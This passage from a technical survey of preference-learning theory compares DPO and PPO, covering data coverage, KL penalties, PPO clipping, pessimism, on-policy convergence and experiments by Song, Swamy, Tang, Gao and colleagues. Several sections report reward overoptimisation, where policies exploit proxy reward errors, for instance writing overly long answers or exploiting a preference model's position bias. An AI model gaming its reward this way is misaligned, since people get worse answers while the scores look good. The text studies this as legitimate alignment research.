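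What remains is to decide which constant applies. The RLHF policy is the optimum of a bounded reward minus a KL penalty, and no move away from π_ref can raise its average score by more than 2R′. If the penalty for a move, β times the KL divergence, were larger than 2R′, the policy would do better by staying at π_ref. This gives the limit of 2R′/β, and local coverage within that distance is enough. (The optimal policy π* lies within the same distance if the true rewards obey the same limit.)

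PPO can enforce this because it computes the KL penalty on the policy's own samples. If the policy gives 9.5% probability to a response that has a one-in-a-million probability under π_ref, about one sample in ten is that response, and each time the penalty lowers its score by 11.5β. The DPO loss imposes no such penalty if the response is absent from the dataset.

Song and colleagues base their negative result on that gap. In their example, π_ref gives all its probability to y₁ and y₂ and none to y₃. They start from the optimal policy and lower the implicit rewards of y₁ and y₂ by √ε each. With ε = 0.0001 and β = 0.1, this multiplies both probabilities by e^(−0.1), or 0.905, and the remaining 9.5% goes to y₃. The mean squared error on the data is exactly ε, but because π_ref gives y₃ no probability, the KL divergence is infinite and J is −∞.

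### What the comparison takes for granted

The infinite loss in this example comes entirely from the KL penalty. True rewards are bounded in the same analysis, so the policy's expected reward can fall only by a limited amount. J would be −∞ even if y₃ were a good answer. If π_ref gave y₃ a probability of one in a million, the policy would fit the data about as well, but y₃ would add only 0.11 to the penalty βKL.

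A second construction, in an appendix by Song and colleagues, is more worrying because it needs no zero probabilities. A response has a reference probability of 1 in 10,000, and the implicit reward overrates it by 10 but is exact everywhere else, so the mean squared error is only 0.01. If all the true rewards are zero and β = 1, the resulting policy gives this response a probability of 0.69. Even if a reward model whose scores cannot exceed 2 gave the response the maximum score, the optimal policy would give it a probability of only 0.0007.

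With β = 0.1, however, both probabilities are above 0.9999. A bounded reward limits the ratio π_RLHF/π_ref to e^(2R′/β), which is 55 for R′ = 2 and β = 1, but e⁴⁰ for β = 0.1. The bound on the KL divergence does not rule out such ratios either. A policy that gives 10% of its probability to a response with a reference probability of 1 in 500,000 has a ratio of 50,000 and a KL divergence just under 1. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio can be exponentially large even when the KL divergence is modest, so they assume that C_loc is reasonably small. The advantage that the theorem gives reinforcement learning is therefore mostly formal unless β is large compared with the range of the rewards.

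In their comparison, Song and colleagues also bound the reward model's scores but not DPO's implicit reward, because, they argue, there is no natural way to clip β log(π/π_ref) as practitioners clip reward-model scores. Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, analyse offline methods with such a bound. They assume that the log-probabilities of all policies lie in a fixed range, and that the policy class contains a policy that fits the preferences on every pair. Under these and some milder assumptions, a small loss on the data guarantees a small KL(π*‖π) if the data cover the optimal policy. The data do not need to cover any other policy.

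This result is compatible with the claim that DPO needs global coverage, because the two analyses use different measures. KL(π*‖π) averages over the optimal policy's responses, so it is small whenever π gives those responses nearly as often as π* does. In the example with y₃, KL(π*‖π) is only 0.1, even though the divergence from π_ref is infinite. Song and colleagues' objective counts every response the trained policy gives, including y₃, which it gives 9.5% of the time. Which measure is more appropriate depends on how much harm an occasional strange answer does.

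Agarwal and colleagues also find that the guarantee weakens when the loss has little curvature near its minimum. DPO's logistic loss flattens out as the gap between two responses grows, while IPO's squared loss does not. In a small study on summarisation, the squared loss did better, as their theory predicts.

The assumption that μ equals π_ref matters at least as much, since it often fails for public datasets. A reward model fitted to such data is accurate on responses from μ, but the KL penalty keeps the policy near π_ref. If π_ref often gives a response that μ never gives, the data don't cover even the reference policy, and staying close to π_ref doesn't keep PPO away from a response that the reward model scores wrongly. The local bound therefore helps only if μ covers policies near π_ref well, which the KL penalty cannot guarantee.

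The negative result shows only that a bad policy fitting the data exists. Gradient descent may not find it, as the example of responses A, B and C showed. The KL penalty is also unlikely to fully explain PPO's performance. Song and colleagues extended DPO with a KL penalty on the policy's own samples, but this hybrid method, HyPO, still performed worse than online RLHF. They suggest that an explicit reward model may generalise better than an implicit one.

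### Covering only the best policy

Requiring the data to cover all policies, or even all those near π_ref, seems excessive when the aim is to find one. *Single-policy coverage* requires only that π*(y|x)/μ(y|x) be at most some constant C. This means the data must include the responses that the optimal policy would give, but can leave out any number of bad ones.

This weaker condition controls the first term of the inequality above, in which r̂ underrates the optimal policy's responses, but not the second. Suppose the reward model scores y₁ at 1.0 from thousands of comparisons and y₃ at 1.5 from only two, while the true rewards are 1 for y₁ and −1 for y₃. The optimal policy mostly gives y₁, which the data cover well, but a learner that ignores the uncertainty in these scores prefers y₃.

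*Pessimism* addresses the second term by subtracting from each score a margin that reflects the score's uncertainty, so poorly covered responses score lower. With margins of 0.05 for y₁ and 3 for y₃, the scores become 0.95 and −1.5, and y₁ ranks higher. If the adjusted score never exceeds the true reward, r̂ − r* is never positive, so the second term cannot increase the shortfall. The remaining error is on responses from π*, which the data cover by assumption.

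Pessimism can make the learner reject a good response. It would reject y₃ even if the true reward of y₃ were 3. The guarantee would not apply in that case, because the best policy would rely on a response that the data hardly cover.

The KL penalty discourages responses that π_ref seldom gives, so it acts as a crude substitute. Song and colleagues conjecture that it is too weak for this purpose, and that standard RLHF has no useful guarantee under single-policy coverage. Results on bandits, one-step decision problems that theorists use to model this kind of training, are consistent with this conjecture. According to *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026), the known methods without pessimism either require coverage of all policies or have bounds with a factor that grows exponentially as the KL penalty weakens. With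 pessimistic rewards, the dependence is polynomial and coverage of the optimal policy is enough. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) describes single-policy coverage as necessary and sufficient for learning in such problems.

Theorists have found it easier to prove that pessimism works than to run it on a language model. Song and colleagues note that an earlier pessimistic algorithm for preference data was computationally intractable. Xiong and colleagues also prove that pessimism makes learning from a fixed dataset efficient, and they derive versions for PPO and DPO.

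All this assumes that each response has its own reward, as in the Bradley–Terry model. When preferences can be cyclic, a response's quality depends on what it is compared with. The natural target is then a minimax winner, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) proves that single-policy coverage cannot guarantee finding one. The proof uses two possible sets of preferences, and the learner knows that one of them is correct. The data cover a minimax winner with a coverage constant of at most 2.6, but no method can reliably do well in both cases. Evaluating the winner requires comparisons with its rivals, which single-policy coverage does not ensure are in the data.

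### Each round of sampling improves the next

So far the behaviour policy has stayed fixed. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when that policy improves during training and each new batch of its responses receives fresh labels.

The analysis uses linear softmax policies. Each response has a feature vector φ(x, y), and a policy multiplies the reference probability of a response by exp(θ·φ(x, y)) and then normalises. Training must find the parameters θ* of the optimal policy, which lie within a distance R of the starting point.

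Their coverage constant compares the spread of features instead of individual probabilities. It is the smallest C for which the optimal policy's responses vary at most C times as much as the sampling policy's in every direction of the feature space. A sampling policy that produces both long and short answers, some formal and some casual, can therefore have good coverage without producing the best answer. This C is never larger than the largest ratio of probabilities and may be much smaller. For the results below, C is the largest value over all sampling policies within distance R of θ*.

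The first result is a lower bound for any learner that receives n labelled pairs, with all the responses drawn from the initial policy. In the worst case, the learner's expected error in θ is at least of order √(C/n), ignoring the dependence on the number of features. It therefore needs at least on the order of C/ε² pairs to reduce the error to ε, where ε is a distance in θ, not a squared reward error. In the hard cases, the initial policy nearly always gives one response, while the optimal policy spreads its probability almost evenly over many. Most pairs drawn from such an initial policy contain the same response twice, so their labels give no information about θ.

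The second result is about on-policy DPO. In each round, the latest policy writes n new pairs, an oracle labels them, and DPO trains on these pairs with the original π_ref as its reference. If r is the distance from θ* before a round and r′ the distance after it, then

r′² is at most proportional to C(r)/n,

where C(r) is the worst coverage of the optimal policy by any policy within distance r of θ*. A better policy has better coverage, and better coverage makes the next batch more informative.

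A calculation that omits the constants shows how quickly this can work. Kim, Yun and colleagues prove that C(r) is at most e^(2r). The calculation sets C(r) equal to this bound and r′² equal to C(r)/n, and starts at a distance of 3 with 1,000 labelled pairs per round.

| Round | Distance from θ* before the round | Coverage constant C(r) | Distance after the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 403 | 0.64 |
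| 2 | 0.64 | 3.6 | 0.060 |
| 3 | 0.060 | 1.1 | 0.034 |

Three rounds use 3,000 pairs. Under the same simplifications, a learner limited to pairs from the initial policy would need about 358,000 to get equally close to θ*. Most of the improvement in coverage comes from the first round. After the third, the distance to θ* hardly shrinks, because 1,000 noisy labels per round are too few to estimate θ* more precisely, even with perfect coverage.

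In general, coverage adds about C ln(1/ε) to the number of pairs the on-policy learner needs, ignoring R and other factors inside the logarithm. For ε = 0.1, that is 2.3C pairs, compared with 100C for the offline learner. Kim, Yun and colleagues call this an exponential separation in overhead, since C is multiplied by 1/ε² offline and by a logarithm on-policy.

However, the total number of labels that on-policy DPO needs is the larger of C ln(R/ε) and R²/ε², up to logarithmic factors. For very small ε the second quantity dominates, and the number of labels both methods need then grows as 1/ε². On-policy DPO still needs fewer labels, by a factor of about C/R², which can be large but no longer increases as ε falls. It also depends on the initial policy's coverage, because its first batch comes from that policy and needs at least about C pairs.

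The table suggests that equal batches are wasteful. Kim, Yun and colleagues show that, under a somewhat stronger assumption about how coverage changes with distance, the batches can shrink after the first round, as long as the last one is large again. The first batch needs many pairs because few of them are informative. By the last round the pairs are informative, but the remaining error is so small that detecting it takes many labels.

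They also remove the dependence on C. Half of each batch comes from the current policy and the other half from a fixed distribution, which they design so that the prompts and responses span the feature space as evenly as possible. Two rounds are then enough, and the number of pairs needed depends on the number of features, R and ε. Developers can compute the fixed distribution before training, although the present method requires a separate calculation for every prompt. This result weakens the case for purely on-policy sampling, because in this model the sampled responses need to reveal the differences between policies, and well-chosen off-policy responses can do that too.

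### What the convergence result requires, and the experiments

The proof needs several conditions that language models do not meet exactly. The policy must be a linear softmax whose features can express the optimal policy. The oracle must label pairs according to the true Bradley–Terry probabilities, so individual labels can be noisy but not systematically biased. With a biased oracle, training converges to the oracle's preferences. Each batch must also exceed a threshold proportional to C. Below that threshold, the first update is not guaranteed to bring the policy closer to θ*, and the cycle of improvement may never start. The main comparison also assumes that β is about 1/R, which keeps the true rewards within a fixed range.

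Kim, Yun and colleagues ran two experiments with real language models. In the first, a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model summarised Reddit posts, and a larger Pythia reward model labelled the preference pairs. On-policy DPO ran for five rounds with new responses in each, while the off-policy control made five passes over the first round's pairs. Averaged over five runs, the on-policy version kept improving in reward score and in win rate against the starting model, as judged by GPT-5 mini. The off-policy version levelled off early and got worse after its first pass.

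For the second experiment, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, with a different reward model as the labeller. They evaluated it on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a language model compares answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The length-controlled score corrects for the judge's bias towards long answers.

| Model | Length-controlled win rate | Plain win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 31.97% | 31.37% |
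| Off-policy DPO, three passes | 41.26% | 41.18% |
| On-policy DPO, round 1 | 39.83% | 37.64% |
| On-policy DPO, round 2 | 43.16% | 40.99% |
| On-policy DPO, round 3 | 45.44% | 43.54% |

On-policy DPO finished about four points ahead on the length-controlled score and two points ahead on the plain score. It was behind after one round, when off-policy DPO had the benefit of three passes, and was still slightly behind on the plain score after two rounds. However, off-policy DPO scored higher on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions (57.16 against 55.54), and on ARC's science questions (65.61 against 64.51).

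These results fit the theory but do not isolate coverage as the cause. In the summarisation experiment, on-policy DPO received new labels in every round, so by the end it had trained on five times as many distinct pairs as the control. Some of its advantage may come from more data, regardless of which policy wrote the responses. A control that drew new pairs from the initial policy in every round would separate the two effects. Three rounds of chat scores are also too few to test whether the error shrinks exponentially.

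The labels in both experiments came from frozen reward models rather than the theorem's exact oracle, so the experiments are closer to ordinary PPO than the theorem is. PPO with a frozen reward model receives no fresh human labels, so the convergence result for on-policy DPO does not cover it. The lower bound applies to any learner whose only information about preferences is a set of labelled pairs from the initial policy, including one that fits a reward model to those pairs and then runs PPO. In the worst case, such a learner still needs on the order of C/ε² human labels to come within ε of θ*, however many responses PPO samples.

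Kim, Yun and colleagues do have a theorem for training against a fixed reward model, though for a different family of methods. In *reward distillation*, the policy generates pairs of responses and learns to match the difference between the reward model's scores for each pair. These scores contain no labelling noise, so the policy converges faster than under on-policy DPO. But the guarantee is never tighter than the reward model's error on the responses that the optimal policy would give. New samples help the policy match the reward model, but they don't reduce that error.

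## How PPO changes its training distribution, and what stays fixed

PPO with a frozen reward model has the same limit as reward distillation. It samples its training responses from the current policy, so they change as the policy changes, but it scores them with a reward model fitted before PPO began.

### One cycle of PPO

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced PPO with tests on simulated robots and Atari games. For a language model, the state s_t is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action a_t is the next token. One cycle has six steps:

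1. Save a copy of the current policy, π_old, and sample a batch of responses from it.
2. Score each finished response with the reward model.
3. Subtract the KL penalty, β log [ π_old(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]. This log-ratio is a sum over tokens, so each token can carry its own share of the penalty.
4. Estimate an advantage for every token.
5. Make several passes over the batch, updating the policy by gradient steps on a clipped objective.
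6. Discard the batch and start again from the updated policy.

The *advantage* of a token, Â_t, is how much better the response turned out than the policy's average from that point on. The value model, V(s_t), estimates this average, so the simplest estimate of the advantage is the total reward from token t to the end, penalties included, minus V(s_t). If the value model predicts 0.6 and the total reward is 1.4, the advantage is 0.8 and the update makes the token more likely. In practice, as *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes, PPO uses generalised advantage estimation, which blends this estimate with others based on only the next few tokens. Those shorter-range estimates vary less from sample to sample but depend more on the value model's accuracy.

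The update in step 5 maximises

L_CLIP(θ) = E over t of [ min( ρ_t Â_t, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â_t ) ], where ρ_t = π_θ(a_t|s_t) / π_old(a_t|s_t).

Here ε is the clipping range. It is often 0.2, in which case clip(…) replaces any ratio outside 0.8 to 1.2 with the nearer bound. The batch came from π_old, but each gradient step changes π_θ, so PPO weights the old samples by the probability ratio ρ_t to make them stand in for samples from the new policy. The ratio is 1 at the start of the cycle and moves away from 1 as the two policies diverge.

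If a token has a probability of 0.10 under π_old and an advantage of 2, raising its probability increases the objective only up to 0.12. If its advantage is −2, lowering the probability increases the objective only down to 0.08. The minimum in the formula preserves the gradient when the probability has moved in the wrong direction. For example, if the probability of the token with advantage −2 has risen to 0.15, the unclipped term is −3 and the clipped term is −2.4. The minimum is −3, so the gradient still pushes the probability back down.

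As *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains, clipping removes the incentive to move the ratio beyond the clipping range but restricts neither the ratio nor the KL divergence. Because tokens share parameters, an update for one token can push another token's ratio past that range. Even so, clipping greatly improved scores in the original experiments on seven simulated robotics tasks. With scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, Schulman and colleagues measured 0.82 with ε = 0.2 and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty.

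PPO clips the ratio between the current policy and π_old, which it replaces every cycle. The KL penalty measures how far the policy has moved from π_ref, which stays fixed. Small changes can therefore add up to a large one. For example, a token whose probability rises by 20% in each of 20 cycles ends up 38 times as likely. Clipping allows this, and only the KL penalty discourages it.

### A bad response that becomes more likely

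One possible summary of the flatmate post is "Advice needed." It leaves out the rent, and π_ref gives it a probability of 0.1%. Suppose training on other short summaries raises its probability to 5%.

PPO now samples the summary about once in 20 draws for this prompt. The reward model scores it −1. With β = 0.1, the KL penalty for a fiftyfold rise in probability is 0.39, so the adjusted score is −1.39. If the value model predicted 0.6, the advantage is about −2, and the update makes the summary less likely. If the summary has four tokens and each falls to 0.8 times its former probability, the probability of the whole summary drops from 5% to 2% in one cycle.

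PPO corrects a bad response more strongly when the policy produces it more often. On average, the push on a response is proportional to its advantage times its probability, because PPO has to sample a response before it can learn from it. PPO barely corrects a bad response that the policy gives once in a million samples, but a response that rare also does little harm. PPO will probably never sample an excellent response that is equally rare, so it won't learn to prefer it.

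Offline DPO has no such feedback. If "Advice needed." is not in the dataset, a rise in its probability from 0.1% to 5% does not itself change the loss. Any correction has to come through parameters it shares with examples in the dataset, for example if the data contain a similar summary that people rejected.

PPO corrects a bad response it has sampled only if the reward model scores that response low. Suppose the reward model wrongly gives "Advice needed." a score of 2. The adjusted score is then 1.61, the advantage is about 1, and PPO makes the summary more likely. The penalty grows with the summary's probability, but slowly. If all other responses score 0.6, the optimum of the KL-regularised objective with β = 0.1 gives this summary more than 99.9% of the probability.

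### The parts that do not adapt

In the usual setup, PPO takes its prompts from a fixed collection. If users later ask about other things, sampling more answers to the old prompts will not show how the policy handles the new ones. The human labels, the reference policy and the reward model are also fixed. The value model keeps learning, but it learns to predict the reward model's scores, so it reproduces any mistakes in them.

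The reward model becomes less reliable during PPO even though it stays fixed. Its training pairs came from the behaviour policy, and the current policy may write fairly similar responses at the start of PPO but may no longer do so after many cycles. The reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs from the original dataset stays the same, so that test cannot detect that its scores for the new responses have become worse.

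Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give length as an example of overoptimisation. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model can learn that length is good in itself. The policy then writes longer and longer answers, past the point where length helps. They report seeing optimised policies produce very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

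### Over-optimisation, with and without a reward model

Measuring the damage requires knowing the true quality of responses throughout training, and human labels are too expensive for that. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced human labellers with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model. It labelled 100,000 pairs, and they used 90,000 of these to train "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then used PPO to train a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy, and scored the policy's responses with the gold model.

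As training went on, the gold score rose, peaked and fell, although the proxy's scores kept improving. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score followed

R(d) = d (a − b log d),

where a and b are constants fitted to the results. The peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1). With the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.4, the gold score peaks at a KL divergence of 20, with a gain of 1.8, and is back where it started at a divergence of 148. With b = 0.3, the peak moves out to a divergence of 106 and the gain rises to 3.1. Larger proxy reward models had smaller values of b and almost the same a, so a policy could move further before quality fell.

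Random error in the proxy explains only part of this. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and the true score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Selecting responses for a high proxy score would then raise true quality, on average, by half as much as the proxy score, but true quality would not fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses outside the proxy's training distribution, where a high proxy score no longer goes with high quality.

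Strong enough selection can cause over-optimisation even when every response comes from the initial policy. In best-of-n sampling, a fixed policy generates n responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The gold score also fell at large n with this method. With n = 60,000, the selected responses are so unusual that their distribution has a KL divergence of about 10 from the policy's ordinary output.

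In these runs, the KL penalty made PPO stop earlier but did not raise the gold score at any given KL divergence, contrary to what the coverage theorems might suggest. Gao and colleagues compare its effect to early stopping and warn that the result may be sensitive to the training settings. They also calculate that retraining the reward model on fresh labels k times during training would add b·d·log k to the gold score if a and b stayed constant, but they did not test this.

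These were GPT-3 models, and Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the constants depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their theoretical model, M comparisons and a limit of K on the KL divergence allow an average reward gain of at most

σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ),

where σ is the spread of the true rewards and p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With p = 0.01 and 100,000 comparisons, the logarithm is 7.6, so allowing a KL divergence above 7.6 does not raise the limit. A million comparisons move that point to 9.9 and raise the highest possible gain by only 14%.

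The limit holds however the policy uses the comparisons, so within this model it applies to both DPO and PPO. But the model assumes that the rewards of different responses are independent, which rules out learning about one response from another. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, the square-root-and-logarithm formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n sampling and a direct reweighting of the policy, but not PPO.

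DPO also over-optimises, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the PPO formula also describes DPO and related methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold score. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Correcting for response length changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate, but it did not stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

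### The argument that new samples add no information

If the reward model is only a summary of the dataset, it is not obvious why sampling new responses and scoring them with it should help at all. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, turn this doubt into a formal argument:

1. The reward model and the DPO policy learn from the same preference pairs.
2. Scoring new samples with that reward model adds no information about people's true preferences.
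3. If the reward model can represent exactly the reward functions that the policy can represent through its log-probabilities, then the best-fitting reward model and the best-fitting policy are the same function in two forms.
4. The online and offline methods therefore have the same optima, whatever the coverage of the dataset.

The data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, implies that scoring new responses with the reward model cannot add to what the dataset contains about people's preferences. Labels record information about those preferences in the dataset, training transfers some of it to the reward model, and the reward model computes its scores from what it has learned, without further human input. The new scores can still be useful to an optimiser, but in principle one could compute the optimal policy for a given reward model without drawing any samples, by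 working backwards through all possible responses.

To prove the part about matching functions, let R be the set of rewards that the reward model can represent, and let R(Π) be the set of log-probability functions log π for all policies π in the policy class Π. For simplicity, the proof sets β to 1 and replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which favours spread-out policies. This removes the reference policy from the DPO loss, which becomes the reward-model loss with log π as the reward. If R and R(Π) are equal, DPO and reward-model training minimise the same loss over the same set, so they find the same minimisers.

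One of those minimisers is a reward r = log π̃ for some policy π̃ in Π. Reinforcement learning on r finds the policy in Π closest in KL divergence to the distribution proportional to exp(r). That distribution is π̃, so reinforcement learning returns π̃, the same policy that offline training produces without a reward model or sampling. A second theorem extends this to DPO with a reference policy, on the further condition that Π contains the best policies for the loss both with and without the reference.

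The proof does not use coverage, but the theorem is about the whole set of optima and does not guarantee that two training runs will pick the same one. With matching sets of functions, the data in the example of responses A, B and C leave π(A) equally unconstrained under both methods.

It also does not contradict the theorems that separate the two methods, because those theorems give the two methods different sets of rewards. Song and colleagues limit the reward model's scores, which gives DPO the larger set. Applying the same limit to DPO would make the sets match again. In the one-parameter example by Gopalan and colleagues, DPO has the smaller set.

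Which assumption is closer to practice depends on the model. Swamy and colleagues treat matching sets as the natural starting point because developers usually give the reward model the same architecture as the policy. Clipping the reward model's scores brings the comparison closer to Song and colleagues' assumptions.

### A gap that the theorem does not predict

Swamy and colleagues tested the prediction on Reddit summaries with Pythia models. They used the DPO loss for both methods so that differences between the DPO and PPO losses could not affect the comparison. The reward model started from the same fine-tuned network as the policy, with one extra layer, and learned from the same human preference pairs.

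For the online method, a policy wrote 25 summaries for each prompt. The reward model ranked them, and the highest and lowest became a new preference pair. GPT-4o then compared the trained models' summaries with ones written by people. A later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* gives these win rates, averaged over three runs:

| Training | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
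| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | – |
| Online DPO, starting from the fine-tuned model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO, starting from the offline DPO model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

When both methods started from the same fine-tuned model and took the same number of gradient steps, online DPO beat offline DPO by about six points at both model sizes. Online DPO also improved a model that had already been through offline DPO, without new human labels. A second pass over the stored pairs helped the smaller model much less. The advantage remained when Swamy and colleagues measured performance by the training objective, which combines fit to the data and closeness to the reference policy, instead of by GPT-4o's ratings.

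The training here was "online" in a weaker sense than PPO is, because the policy generated all its responses in one batch before the online training stage. The pairs were therefore on-policy only at the first step. Unlike the offline pairs, each one also contrasted the best and worst of 25 attempts, and that sharper contrast may account for part of the six points.

### Explanations that Swamy and colleagues tested

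One possible explanation is that on-policy responses have value in themselves, which Tang and colleagues concluded in 2024. Swamy and colleagues reply that the labels on the new responses come from a reward model that learned from the old ones. This makes the new pairs redundant as evidence about preferences, but gradient descent may not have extracted everything from the old pairs, so how on-policy responses might help remains an open question.

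They accept that offline DPO's weaker control over distance from the reference policy contributes to the gap, but doubt that it is the whole cause. HyPO's KL penalty had not closed the gap, and SimPO, an offline method with no reference policy, does well on several benchmarks. Their own experiment also used the same DPO regulariser for the online and original pairs. This last point is weaker than it looks because only the online pairs came from the reference policy, which gave the regulariser better coverage on that side.

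Swamy and colleagues nearly tripled the number of prompts for online DPO, and the win rate barely rose, from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger one. This seems to count against the idea that redundant samples make optimisation easier even when the original data already determine the answer, because more of them should then have helped more.

Another suggestion is that reward models benefit more than policies from varied data, and the human comparisons did include summaries from many models. To test this, Swamy and colleagues built a narrower dataset in which the fine-tuned 1.4B model wrote every summary and GPT-4o chose the winners. Even with this less varied data, offline DPO reached 56.8% and a further round of online DPO raised that to 65.2%.

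In the same experiment, online DPO from the fine-tuned model scored 58.8%, only two points above offline DPO, compared with more than six points in the main experiment. Most of the gap disappeared once the stored responses came from the starting policy. Swamy and colleagues find this unsurprising, since both methods now trained on samples from the same model but used different labellers. The labels for the stored responses had also changed, coming from the model that judged the results instead of from people, so the source of the responses may not explain the whole improvement.

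The results supported the remaining idea, that reward models generalise better to unfamiliar responses. The next table compares three kinds of reward that started from the same network and learned from the same pairs. It shows the average likelihood each assigned to held-out human choices, where higher is better.

| Type of reward | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO's implicit reward | 0.526 | 0.545 |
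| Policy log-probability without a reference policy | 0.567 | 0.598 |
| Separate reward model | 0.593 | 0.610 |

When these rewards were used to pick the best of n new summaries, with n up to 25, they ranked in the same order for large enough n. But the separate reward model was already better on familiar data, so its better generalisation has to be explained separately. Swamy and colleagues looked for that explanation in the difference between judging a text and writing one.

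### Judging a summary and writing one

The paper's hypothesis is that the difference between online and offline methods comes from a *generation–verification gap*: it is easier to learn to judge responses than to produce good ones. A judge can check whether a finished summary mentions the rent, while a writer has to choose each word with all possible continuations in view.

The mathematics reflects this. A policy's score for a next token has to summarise the rewards of every response that could follow from it:

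Q(s, a) = log Σ exp( r(y) ), summed over all complete responses y that begin with s followed by a.

The reward r(y) may be a simple function while Q is complicated. Because DPO fits a policy, it has to learn something like Q from the preference pairs. The online method learns r from those pairs and then uses reinforcement learning to turn r into a policy, which requires computation but no additional labels.

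Two networks of equal size can represent equally complicated functions, so this alone would not produce a gap. The hypothesis adds that neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples, even when they are large enough to represent complicated ones. Fitting the reward model therefore tends to produce a simple reward, and the second stage searches only among policies that are optimal for simple rewards. Offline DPO searches among all policies, so it needs more data to find a good one. Swamy and colleagues prove that offline training would match the online result if it searched only the smaller set, but the only practical way they know to do this is to train a reward model first.

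In their experiments, a 1.4B reward model did almost as well as a 6.9B one at choosing the best of several summaries written by a 6.9B policy. For a 1.4B policy, larger reward models brought no clear improvement. Judging these summaries seems to need less model capacity than writing them.

The gap was also expected to disappear on two other tasks. In one, the summaries were only two words long, so there was little to plan. Offline DPO won 21.9% of comparisons, and a further round of online DPO raised this only to 23.2%. In the other, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a summary appear in the same order in a human-written one. A judge that could not see the human summary would have to know its text, which would also be enough to write it out. Offline DPO scored 0.354, a further online round gave 0.352, and a second offline pass gave 0.358.

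Both results fit the hypothesis, but they also fit other explanations. Two-word summaries are much easier to cover with data. At a probability ratio of 1.2 per token, the coverage ratio is about 9,100 for a fifty-token summary but only 2.5 for five tokens. A reward model that has to guess an unseen text will also be poor at ranking new samples, so no method that relies on it should gain much. In the ROUGE-L test, the offline pairs were already the best and worst of 25 samples from the fine-tuned policy, so offline DPO had the kind of data that only the online method had in the main experiment.

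If the hypothesis is right, more preference data should eventually remove the gap, because enough comparisons would determine the policy directly. In the earlier version of the work, Swamy and colleagues trained on different fractions of the human dataset and found that online DPO led by a roughly constant 10 to 12 points. They infer that even the full dataset is far too small to determine a good summarisation policy. A constant lead fits this explanation only if the reward model also becomes more complicated as the data increase, which they suggest but did not measure.

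The hypothesis also helps reconcile the equivalence theorem with the results that separate the methods. Song and colleagues limit the reward model's scores, while Swamy and colleagues argue that training on limited data reaches only the simpler reward functions in the set. In both accounts, the advantage over offline DPO comes from restrictions on the reward that DPO does not share. This advantage lasts only as long as the simple reward remains accurate on the responses the policy has moved towards.

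## Experiments that keep the loss and change the source of responses

Swamy and colleagues gave both methods the DPO loss, so a difference between losses could not explain the gap they measured. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind had already made a similar comparison on four datasets in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, and had separately tested several explanations.

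In Tang and colleagues' online method, the current policy generates two responses to a prompt, a preference model picks the better one, and the policy takes a gradient step on the IPO loss. The offline method takes the same step on a stored pair. Unlike PPO, the online method has no value model, clipping or numerical reward. Tang and colleagues left PPO out because it needs on-policy samples by design and has no obvious offline version. They expect some of their findings to apply to PPO, but they did not check.

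### One loss, two sources of responses

The four datasets contain human comparisons of Reddit summaries, replies in Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, replies in its harmlessness dialogues, and chatbot answers from Chat Arena, a public website where visitors compare two models.

Like Gao and colleagues, the team used a large model in place of human labellers. They trained an 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model on the human choices, then used it to relabel the stored pairs. They trained the offline policy directly on these relabelled pairs. For the online policy, they trained a 770-million-parameter proxy preference model on the same pairs and used it to judge every new response. The golden model labelled none of the responses that the online policy generated during training, so both methods relied on the same golden labels. The policies also had 770 million parameters.

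A preference model takes two responses together and estimates the probability that the first is better. Such models tend to favour the response in one position, and online training easily exploited this bias, so Tang and colleagues ran the proxy model on each pair in both orders.

The design helped offline training in two ways. The initial policy had been fine-tuned on both responses of every stored pair, so the offline data were nearly on-policy at the start. Offline training was also tuned more, with three learning rates, three values of β and up to 20,000 steps, while the online runs used one configuration of 4,000 steps with 32 pairs per step.

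Tang and colleagues measured quality by having the golden model compare each policy's responses to 2,048 prompts with those of a fixed opponent, a policy trained online with the golden model as the judge. They plotted the win rate against the KL divergence from the initial policy, which shows how much quality each method gained for a given divergence. They did not equalise computation between the methods, and online training needs more.

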